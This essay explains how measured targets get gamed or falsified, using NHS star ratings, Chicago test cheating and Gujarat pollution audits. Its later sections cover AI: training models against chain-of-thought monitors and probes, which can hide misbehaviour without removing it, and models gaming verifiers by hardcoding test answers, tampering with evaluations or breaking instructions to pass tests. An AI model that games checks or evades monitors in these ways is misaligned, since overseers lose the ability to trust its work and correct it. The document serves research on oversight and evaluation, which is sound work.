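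In this example, commitment removes only about 9% of the error. It can remove much more if the people with the lowest η are the best at gaming, as when sellers who buy fake reviews also cut corners on their products. In an extreme case, the re-fitted rule is barely better than ignoring the data, while the committed rule is almost perfect. The university may also value gaming ability, γ, perhaps because students who can prepare well for a test also do well on their courses. With the numbers used here, if γ makes up more than 38% of what the university wants to predict, the advice reverses and it should put more weight on the test than the re-fitted rule does.

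### Effort that improves what is scored

That model treats all effort spent on raising a score as wasted, but a student can also raise a test score by learning the subject. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule based only on scores can get people to choose useful effort like this. In their main example, a teacher grades a test and some homework. Studying raises both scores, but a student can also raise the test score by cheating or the homework score by copying from the internet.

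Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test score and homework score, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score alone. If the grade depends only on the test, cheating raises it more than studying does. But if the test and the homework each count for half, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying raises the grade the most whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds, even though cheating raises the test score faster and copying raises the homework score faster.

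Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the teacher can find suitable weights exactly when

(points on the test per hour of study / per hour of cheating) + (points on the homework per hour of study / per hour of copying) ≥ 1

Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the sum would be 0.8. A student could then replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same two scores, and have 12 minutes left to raise them further, so no grading rule that rewards higher scores could make the student study.

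The general result similarly compares one hour of the activity that the evaluator wants with the least time in which some mix of activities would produce scores at least as high. If that minimum is under an hour, no rule that rewards higher scores can induce the activity. Otherwise a weighted sum of the scores can, so a more complicated rule is unnecessary. A second measure can therefore help even if people can game it too, as long as real work raises both. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, by contrast, the problem arose because nothing measured the second task.

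The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows these exchange rates and faces one person, or many identical ones. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes later work in which people differ and nonlinear rules can do things that weighted sums cannot. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a version by Harris and colleagues with several rounds. Learning carries over between rounds but gaming does not, so the evaluator can induce a wider range of good behaviour. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the pass mark choose manipulation, which takes little effort but might fail, over improvement, which is reliable but takes more effort.

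### Star ratings in the English health service

From 2001 to 2005, England's National Health Service (NHS) put a great deal of weight on a few published measures with pass marks. Each NHS trust, a public body that runs services such as hospitals or ambulances, received between zero and three stars a year. A few key targets counted most towards the rating, and several dozen other indicators counted less. *Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) reports that six of the nine key targets for hospital trusts concerned waiting times.

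Three-star trusts gained more freedom from central control, while the chief executives of zero-star trusts risked their jobs. In the first year the health secretary called the twelve zero-star hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their posts. Nurses at one zero-star hospital asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they wore their uniforms. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet production targets.

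Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland also set targets but had no star ratings or comparable penalties. In Wales, managers thought missing a waiting-time target would bring their hospital extra money. Health spending per head rose at a similar rate in England and Wales, and before 2001 the two countries organised their hospitals in much the same way. Comparing them is therefore a reasonable test of what the penalties did.

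### The eight-minute limit

The main target for England's ambulance trusts was to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. A trust that reached fewer than 65% in that time got no stars. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports how many trusts met this standard and three others. Category B and C calls are less urgent. The standard for the longer time limit, which was 14 minutes for urban trusts and 19 for rural ones, was 95% of calls. There were 32 trusts in the first year and 31 in the others.

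| Standard | Role in the ratings | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| A within 14 or 19 minutes | Key target | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| B and C within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor, then dropped | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 (first half-year) |
| B and C within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

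Trusts improved most on the standard that was hardest to meet and could lose them their stars, and did not improve on the one that carried no reward. In the mid-2000s, ambulances in the other three UK countries were still reaching fewer than 60% of category A calls in time. The Welsh government had set the same 75% target for 2001, but lowered it to 65% and then to 60% when the service missed it. Auditors checked whether Wales put more calls in category A, and found that English definitions would have changed the number by only 0.6%. The Welsh service also spent more per head than rural services in England.

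Some of the English improvement was false. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, then the health regulator, plotted how many calls each trust had answered at each response time. The numbers should fall unevenly, but without a sudden jump, as the times get longer. At some trusts they spiked at eight minutes and dropped immediately afterwards. For trusts with a clear break, the inspectors fitted a line to the calls between seven and eight minutes and used it to predict the number between eight and nine. Most of the actual numbers fell outside the range that chance would explain. About a third of trusts had "corrected" response times so that late calls appeared to be on time. One trust had a spike at every minute because staff had rounded the times they wrote down.

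The inspectors estimated that corrections improved a trust's figure by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. The trusts that improved also made changes that should speed up ambulances. For example, Essex bought vehicles and improved its staffing, and London raised its share from 40% to 75.1% with a plan to improve the service. Bevan and Hamblin conclude, probably rightly, that the improvement was substantial, although the inspectors' estimate covers only one kind of manipulation.

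They were more worried about definitions. Trusts decided for themselves which calls belonged in category A, and the share ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%. Trusts also started timing responses at different moments. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if an ambulance could reach it in time, but the inspectors found hard evidence of this at just one. Fixed differences between trusts could not explain an improvement over time, but a trust could have produced one by gradually narrowing its definition.

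Manipulation continued after the inspectors exposed it. In 2006 a government audit found that six of the 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. Control-room staff at the Wiltshire service, which the inspectors had earlier found to be among the worst offenders, changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

Pursuing the target made ambulances faster, but the target became less informative. Before the ratings, trusts' figures ranged from 42% to 87%, so an exaggeration of 6% would rarely have made a bad service look like a good one. By 2004–05 they ranged from 68% to 88%, and the same exaggeration could lift a trust from 71% to above the 75% target. The public could no longer learn much by comparing the figures of two trusts near the target.

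Kleinberg and Raghavan's model does not quite fit what happened. Altering a record takes seconds and buying ambulances takes years, so by their condition no target should have induced the real improvements. But their model assumes that gaming keeps the same advantage over real effort however much gaming there is. A control room can plausibly change eight minutes and ten seconds to eight minutes, but a twenty-minute response would be much harder to disguise. Trusts far below the target had to make real changes as well.

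The comparison with Wales also shows a limit to Frankel and Kartik's advice to use data less. Their university wants only to judge applicants accurately. The English government also wanted ambulances to arrive sooner, and Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that a decision-maker who wants people to raise x should choose a higher β. Welsh managers had little reason either to falsify their response times or to improve them. Bevan and Hamblin suspect that people don't take a measurement system seriously if it gives nobody a reason to cheat.

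The star ratings did not record survival, so they cannot show whether faster ambulances saved lives. The government justified the target with an estimate that it could save up to 1,800 people under 75 a year who had heart attacks. In Scottish data from the 1990s, only 6% of people whose hearts had stopped survived to leave hospital, and researchers estimated that reaching them within eight or five minutes would raise this to between 8% and 10%. These figures were collected when the target was not influencing crews. The goal of saving lives has no sharp limit at eight minutes, yet ambulance staff told inspectors that arriving after 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure.

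### Hospital waiting times

English hospitals had to cut the longest wait for planned treatment from 18 months to 6 by the end of 2005, in yearly steps. At the end of March 2003, they reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months. According to Bevan and Hood, 10% of patients on waiting lists in Scotland were over that limit, as were 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The Scottish figure may be too low, because Scotland's published statistics left out many people who were waiting.

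Besley and colleagues estimated how much of this was due to the penalties by comparing the change at each English hospital trust with the change at Welsh ones. Anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique, doesn't affect the comparison. At a trust with a waiting list of median size, the 18-, 15- and 12-month targets eliminated waits above each limit. The 9-month target cut the number of people waiting between 9 and 12 months by 67%. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) made a similar comparison with Scotland in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* They used three sets of data to get round the problem with the published figures, and also found that the English regime had reduced long waits.

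A hospital can shorten its maximum wait without shortening its average wait. For example, it can meet a 12-month limit by treating someone who has waited 11 months ahead of someone who has waited two. Besley and colleagues found some evidence that English hospitals reordered patients this way at first, and that it increased the average wait.

Other responses to the targets did obvious harm. One large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. The hospital recorded 25 patients who lost their sight as a result over two years, which is probably an underestimate. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. Another rule required hospitals to move emergency patients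 from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and some complied by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

Auditors also found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, although some of the errors came from junior staff following bad procedures. In spot checks at 41 trusts, auditors found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Nobody audited the data systematically, so the extent of the gaming is unknown. Bevan and Hood suggest that ministers may have preferred not to look for it.

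Emergency departments offer the best check, because patient surveys provided something close to a held-out measure. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours there, and by the spring of 2004 the official figure was 5.3%. But in the 2002–03 survey, 69% of patients said they had spent less than four hours in the department, while 139 of 158 trusts officially recorded 90%. Two years later, 77% of patients reported spending less than four hours, while the official figure was 96%.

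Gaming does not explain the whole gap, since patients may misremember or count from a different starting point. The change between the two surveys is more informative than the gap, because the same biases probably affected both. The share of patients who reported a stay within the target rose by eight percentage points, which suggests that waits did get shorter, but in 2004–05 nearly a quarter still reported a longer stay.

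### Did the targets do more harm than good?

In 2006 Bevan and Hood wrote that nobody knew how far the reported improvements were genuine. Bevan (2009) was more confident, answering no to the title question of *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* and calling the regime "the worst system ever invented, except for all the others". Bevan declared having helped design the star ratings at the Commission for Health Improvement. The case rests mainly on comparisons between countries, in which England had the shortest waits and the fastest ambulances despite spending the least per head. Bevan took gaming as a sign that managers cared about the targets, and wanted the system to include audits and random checks.

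Bevan also argued that quicker treatment improves health, particularly for cancer and life-threatening emergencies, and that longer waits had not given Wales better results. Wales had higher death rates from heart disease, stroke and other conditions that health care can treat. In a study of four hospitals near the border, the Welsh one had the highest death rate, and it was rising. This part of the case is weaker because national death rates depend on far more than hospital care, and one hospital cannot represent Wales.

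James Gubb of the think tank Civitas took the other side in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009). He argued that the NHS's hardest problems were poor communication, leadership and teamwork, and that targets had made all of them worse. On this view, staff become selfish or passive when managers treat them that way. Gubb preferred Toyota's "lean" approach, which tries to improve the whole process of work. Civitas' *Target failed?* (2009) quotes the journalist Nigel Hawkes on Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust that had just become notorious for poor care. Hawkes complained that the NHS treated each such failure as a freak event, blamed the managers and set new targets.

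*Space, place and (waiting) time* makes the more specific criticism that hospitals carried out few extra treatments overall and met the targets by treating the people who had waited longest ahead of people with more urgent needs. If so, some of the benefit to long waiters came from making sicker patients wait longer, and no star rating would have shown this. The early rise in average waits that Besley and colleagues found fits this account, though it does not show how many urgent patients were harmed.

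There is strong evidence that penalties reduced very long waits and made ambulances faster, even after allowing for the gaming that inspectors found. The evidence on how this affected patients' health is much weaker. The critics identified serious harms, but they did not show net harm, because nobody added up those harms and compared them with the suffering that shorter waits prevented. Gubb's argument also implies that Wales, with its gentler regime, should have gained something in quality that England lost, but there is little sign of that.

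Scotland later held its own services to account more strictly and came to match England's performance, according to *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a London School of Economics summary of Bevan's research. The summary also says that penalties work when a target accurately measures something important and is hard to manipulate, and it gives ambulance response times as an example. A third of trusts managed to manipulate them, so "hard" can only mean that the distortion was small compared with the improvement. The distortion may not stay small, because *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* found that hospitals got better at gaming a similar target the longer it was in force.

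## Falsified records and concealed failures

Concealment means altering what the checker sees, so that a failure is recorded as a success or not recorded at all. A Wiltshire control room did this when it changed the times of its ambulance calls and reported a false figure. An English hospital that met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling follow-ups was gaming the target rather than concealing a failure. It did see its new patients on time, and an auditor who recounted the appointments would have got the same figure.

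Gaming and falsification both widen the gap between the score and the goal, but only a gamed score holds up when someone independent repeats the measurement. Pupils who have rehearsed the format of an exam, for example, will do well on it again next week. People have little reason to repeat a falsified measurement, though, because the failures that would have aroused suspicion are missing from the record. Researchers can measure concealment only if they are able to go back and check, as two groups of economists did in Chicago's schools and in factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

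### Cheating by teachers in Chicago

Every May, pupils in Chicago's public schools sat a multiple-choice exam in reading and mathematics. Until 1996, teachers and parents mainly used the results to see how a child was getting on. The city then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and a school that failed to improve could lose its entire staff. From 1997, pupils in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up. Schools received the papers a week or two before the exam. Afterwards, staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave them a chance to change answers.

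Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), estimated how often teachers or administrators cheated, using every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave between 1993 and 2000. Their method combines two signs. One is a jump in a class's scores that does not last. They ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against other classes in the same subject, grade and year, and computed

(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils' gain next year)²

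A class with a rank of 0.98 this year and 0.05 the next scores 1.86. If good teaching produced the gain, the pupils should keep much of it and make ordinary progress the following year. A rank of 0.5 in that second year would give a score of only 1.21.

The other sign is a suspicious pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, given their background and scores in other years. They then looked for unlikely blocks of identical answers, answers that agreed too closely across the class, and agreement concentrated on a few questions. They also looked for pupils who got more hard questions right and more easy ones wrong than others with the same total score.

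An honest class can show suspicious answers or a large temporary jump in scores by chance, so Jacob and Levitt relied on how often the two occurred together. Among the three quarters of classes with the least suspicious answers, the chance of a large temporary jump rose only slightly as the answers became more suspicious, but it rose sharply near the top of the range. They extended the nearly flat line to the top and counted the excess above it as cheating, assuming that the line would have stayed straight if everyone had been honest.

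This method flagged between 3.4% and 5.6% of classes each year for cheating on at least one of the four parts of the exam, depending on the cut-offs. Jacob and Levitt estimate that at least 4–5% of classes cheated, and their simulations suggest that the true figure is higher. When they altered six answers for half of a class, the method flagged the class less than 60% of the time. When they altered three answers for a quarter of the class, it did so 4% of the time. It wrongly flagged a simulated good teacher, whose pupils made the same gains as in the six-answer case, 2% of the time. It flagged none of the imaginary classes made up of pupils from all over the city.

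Cheating also rose where the new policies put pressure on teachers. In classes one standard deviation below average, school probation raised the probability of cheating on a given test by about 0.43 percentage points, and the promotion rule raised it by 0.65 points, from a base of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. These are large responses to fairly mild threats, since the city did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation in those years. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that mixed two grades, where a teacher would have had to falsify two different exams.

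### The retest

In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of the school system, invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to help choose classes for a retest, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). Three to four weeks after the original exam, central office staff gave 117 classes another version and kept the answer sheets under close guard. The following year's scores did not yet exist, so the selection used only the gain since 2001 and the answer patterns. In the table, 15 points is about a year's normal progress. The figures for the random group combine reading and mathematics.

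| Classes retested | Number | Reading gain before retest | Change on reading retest | Mathematics gain before retest | Change on mathematics retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers only | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous accusation | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | no retest | no retest |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
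| Random choice | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

Scores might fall on a retest even without cheating. Pupils knew the retest did not count and may have tried less hard, and luck alone would make classes with exceptional gains fall back a little. But the random group lost only 2.3 points, so lack of effort cannot explain much. The mathematics results are a better test of whether luck explains the falls than the reading results, which look more dramatic. In mathematics, the prime suspects lost three times as much as the classes with ordinary answers, although both groups had made almost the same gains.

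The school system opened investigations into all 29 classes with especially large falls. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one earlier case in a decade in which it had disciplined anyone for cheating on this exam.

The retest could not distinguish good teaching from exam drill. Jacob and Levitt cite evidence that much of the improvement under high-stakes testing does not carry over to other tests of the same skills.

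### Auditors who depended on the polluters

Chicago let the people it was judging handle the answer sheets they were judged on. An outside auditor helps only if the auditor has nothing to gain from a false report. In Gujarat, a 1996 court order requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up readings without taking samples.

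Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their two-year experiment covered all 473 plants subject to such audits in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants for a new system, in which they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

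The other plants kept choosing and paying their auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of these plants too. Auditors had reported 7% of the sampled plants above the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Some of the plants that auditors placed just under the limit were far cleaner, so the reports identified neither the best plants nor the worst. The reason may have been that inventing an unremarkable figure was cheaper than measuring.

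Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings at these plants were within the limit, and auditors falsely reported another 29% as compliant. The new system reduced this false reporting by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors still adjusted their figures. Under the new system, 39% of reported particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

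The change came more from incentives than from better auditors. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two systems and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant in the new system. They could not separate the effects of the four changes, which support each other. With higher fees alone, for example, an auditor could just keep the extra money. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but this evidence is weaker because they began at every plant in the new system at the same time.

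About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from a research centre that runs randomised trials, reports a 28% reduction. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping the readings because those plants had a history of violations and high readings on other occasions.

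The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the pollution cuts, and many of them were still over the limit afterwards, so an evaluation that counted only compliant readings would have missed the improvement. These plants also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases less than 1.5 times over it.

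The regulator changed its rules for the whole state on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie's *Truth telling third party audits and response*. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors at random. Duflo and colleagues caution that the effect could weaken if back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### When a detector becomes a target

Gujarat's back-checks measured the pollution again, so an auditor could not get a false reading accepted without corrupting a second inspector. Detectors like the Chicago method are themselves proxies, because they look for signs that usually accompany cheating. The Chicago method worked on teachers who had no reason to hide those signs, because the method did not yet exist. Once people know that an authority will punish certain signs, they can either stop misbehaving or continue without leaving the signs.

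Suppose 10 of 100 cases involve misbehaviour, and a detector flags 9 of them and no innocent ones. The authority then starts punishing every flagged case. Half of the offenders the detector used to catch stop misbehaving, and the other half learn to evade detection.

| | Before punishment | After punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 9 | 0 |
| Cases of misbehaviour | 10 | 5.5 |
| Unflagged cases | 91 | 100 |
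| Unflagged cases that misbehave | 1 | 5.5 |
| Misbehaving share of unflagged cases | 1.1% | 5.5% |

The detector has cut misbehaviour by almost half, but it is no longer informative. The chance of misbehaviour after a clean result used to be 1.1% and is now 5.5%. If a share r of the flagged cases reform and the rest hide, 10 − 9r cases of misbehaviour remain, which is anywhere from 1 to 10. The number of alarms is zero whatever r is, so the authority cannot tell from it whether the flagged cases all reformed or all hid.

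Whether the authority is better off depends on what it used to do with the alarms. If it only counted them, it is better off, because there is now less misbehaviour. If it stopped every flagged case before any harm was done, it is worse off, because the number of cases that get through has risen from one to 5.5.

A second, held-out detector can reveal r. If it catches 60% of misbehaviour using signs unrelated to the first detector's, its alarms will fall from 6 to 3.3, in line with the true decline. But if the tricks that fool the first detector also fool the second, it will catch only 60% of the one case that was hidden from the start. Its alarms will then fall from 6 to 0.6, and the authority will conclude that almost everyone has reformed.

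### Should developers train AI models against detectors?

AI developers face this choice when they look for misbehaviour such as lying to users or cheating on tasks. They can check a model's answers, read its chain of thought (the working that many models write out before answering), or use a probe, a small program that checks the model's internal activity for signs of deception. Any of these can supply a penalty during training, but whether developers should use them that way has been disputed since 2025.

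Training a model against the methods used to find out how it produced its output is usually called "the most forbidden technique", a name coined by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* quotes. On this view, developers should train only on the output itself. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model's visible reasoning can hide misbehaviour without ending it. The best argument for a ban is that this kind of failure is hard to learn from. Developers can normally see when a method has failed and try another, but here the monitor stops flagging misbehaviour whether the training has removed it or only hidden it.

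*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* argues that repeated training against detectors makes the problem worse. Each round removes the faults the detectors catch, further training produces new ones, and after many rounds the remaining faults are the ones hardest to detect. If each round turned another 10 of the 100 cases bad and the same proportions held, five rounds would leave 27.5 hidden cases and no alarms. The post therefore proposes that developers run their evaluations on the version from before the detector training and release that version alongside the new one. This would preserve the alarms, but only for the older model. They could show which faults the training had to deal with, but not whether it removed or hid them.

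Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, argues for at least studying the practice in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. All training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on a model's answers but forbid training on its internal activity. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internal activity, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Training also tends to find the easiest route to a better score, so a detector only needs to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn.

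Nanda worries more about retraining a probe every few steps to keep up with the model than about training against a fixed probe, because retraining pushes the model towards internal activity that no probe can read. With a fixed probe, developers can probably train a new one afterwards as a check. Nanda also doubts there is much to protect yet, since no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough to serve as a final test. That is a fair point, but detectors that unreliable would also be poor to train on.

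The form of training may matter too. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* points out that standard reinforcement learning doesn't tell the model how to change its internal activity to satisfy a probe, so evasion must first arise by chance. One commenter on Nanda's post still expects reinforcement learning to be worse, because what the model learns might fool many probes, whereas direct pressure would probably break only the one in use. Nanda wants the research mainly because experiments could settle this.

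*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) is more permissive and tentatively favours training on several accurate detectors of different kinds. If their blind spots barely overlap, behaving well may be easier to learn than hiding from all of them. The post also prefers gentler responses than a penalty, such as repairing the task that allowed the cheating or teaching the model the principle it broke. One study it lists, by the safety organisation FAR, found that training against lie detectors can produce either honesty or evasion. A weakness of the proposal is that the overlap between blind spots is hard to measure, and critics replied that the burden of proof lies with those who want to train on a detector.

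Developers can also use a detector to reject finished models instead of training them to pass it, as Matt MacDermott proposes in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). Someone looking for a French speaker could ask passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first to succeed would probably speak French. But if a poster round the corner offered a million pounds for the translation, the first person to see the poster would look the phrase up.

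In MacDermott's example, 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, meaning models that do not have the aims their developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains models to pass, and passing is easy to learn, every model passes and only 10% are aligned. If the developer leaves the test out of training and discards every model that fails, the calculation is

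odds after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned)

or 1/9 × 9, which is even odds. This takes five or six training runs on average, a heavy cost when each run is expensive. With a weaker test the benefit nearly vanishes. MacDermott considers the case where 1% of models are aligned and these are only twice as likely to pass, which raises the chance to just 2%.

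The same formula shows when training on the detector would be the better choice. Training on it may ruin the test, reducing the ratio of pass rates to 1, but it may also raise the prior odds that a model is aligned. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, a developer with a worthless test would do better than one who had kept the test intact, and would need only one run. The unknown r from the earlier example is how much of the change is real, and the developer cannot measure it with the detector used in training.

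That is why a held-out measure matters even to developers who think training on detectors is worth the risk. The Gujarat experiment had something close to one in its final pollution survey, which affected nobody's pay. The survey could therefore show that plants had become cleaner, not just that auditors and back-checkers agreed, although mostly the same colleges carried it out. A developer can also make a held-out measure less informative without training on it. If a team keeps changing its methods until a detector stops flagging the model, it is selecting for models that the detector misses, only more slowly than training would. A developer should therefore consult its most trusted detectors least often while it is still adjusting the model.

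## How AI systems game automated checks

For mathematics and software, an AI developer can often replace a learned reward model with an ordinary program that computes a verifiable reward. Developers had good reason to expect such programs to be harder to game. Strong optimisation tends to find unfamiliar answers that a reward model overrates, but a program that compares an answer with a known solution doesn't make this error. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code* that in mathematics, matching the known answer is nearly the same as solving the problem, so there is little to exploit.

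Software tests are easier to game because they cover only some possible inputs. Many models also now work as agents, which run commands and edit files over many steps, so they can often read or even change the tests.

### What a finite set of tests leaves open

Suppose a user wants a function that adds up the digits of a whole number, and the test suite lists three cases.

| Input | Right answer |
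|---|---|
| 12 | 3 |
| 305 | 8 |
| 999 | 27 |

A function that stores these three pairs and looks up the answer passes every test. It has nothing to return for any other input, such as 13, so it is right for only three of the million whole numbers from 0 to 999,999. The test program worked correctly, but nearly all of the 100% proxy score is discrepancy between the score and the function's true accuracy.

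Adding more tests doesn't help if the model can see them, because it can store those answers too. A single hidden test, using a number chosen at random from that million, would almost certainly expose the stored answers. But hidden tests are much less likely to catch a program that is nearly right. A program that fails on a share e of inputs passes k random hidden tests with probability (1 − e)ᵏ, so one that fails on 5% of inputs passes ten hidden tests 60% of the time.

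*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found models listing answers in this way on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and states which of them go east. The model must find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". A checker that only applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle will also accept a list of the eastbound trains' names. Helff and colleagues therefore checked every answer again after renaming all the trains and cars, which breaks a list of names but not a rule about features such as colour. They gave each model 1,000 puzzles and counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

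| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |

Eight other models, apparently not trained on verifiable rewards, took no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues conclude that only models with such training show the behaviour. The pattern is suggestive, but they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models they tested took no shortcuts despite training on verifiable rewards. The third, OLMo-3.1, took some shortcuts and had more of that training than OLMo-3.

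Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a model with 7 billion weights for about 500 steps, scoring one with the original check and the other with the check that uses new names. For the first copy, the two checks agreed until about step 250. After that, its score kept rising on the original check but levelled off on the renamed puzzles, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy developed no gap. Only the checker differed between the runs, so the weaker check must have caused the shortcuts, at least for this model and this kind of puzzle.

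### Tests that no honest program can pass

Renaming can reveal cheating on logic puzzles, but most software has no equally neat test for it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) instead made honest success impossible. They took short contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and faults in real software projects from the SWE-bench benchmark, then altered the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected answer. In the "conflicting" version, they kept an existing test and added a copy that expected a different answer, so the tests also contradicted each other. They told the models to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed had broken its instructions.

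GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% of the conflicting ones, and only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. The same model can therefore look honest or very dishonest depending on the task.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) object in *EvilGenie* that many of the passes in *ImpossibleBench* came from correcting a test that was wrong, which a user might welcome even after forbidding it. The objection is fair. The *ImpossibleBench* rates measure how readily a model breaks an instruction when nothing else will work, so they are weak evidence of how often it cheats in ordinary work.

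### Cheating when honest work would succeed

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with an honest solution, such as cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up a program and restoring missing records. A monitor recorded every command and every file the models opened. Thaman sorted the exploits into six categories:

- using leaked answers
- tampering with the evaluation
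- skipping required steps
- producing output that has the right form but lacks the content
- tailoring the work to the visible checks
- disrupting the grading

A run could count as an exploit even if its final answer was right.

Cheating rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same opportunities to cheat but took about twice as many steps to complete honestly. All 13 models cheated more on these. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%, and the two Claude models went from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%. Chance could explain the Claude increases, but not an increase in all 13 models. When Thaman joined tasks into chains, cheating jumped at the fifth step, the first one where the models could not check their own results.

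Simple hardening of the environment, such as restricting access to files and verifying each step, reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Hardening takes little effort and is clearly worth doing. But it works by removing opportunities to cheat, so the lower exploit rate does not mean that the models became less inclined to do so. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

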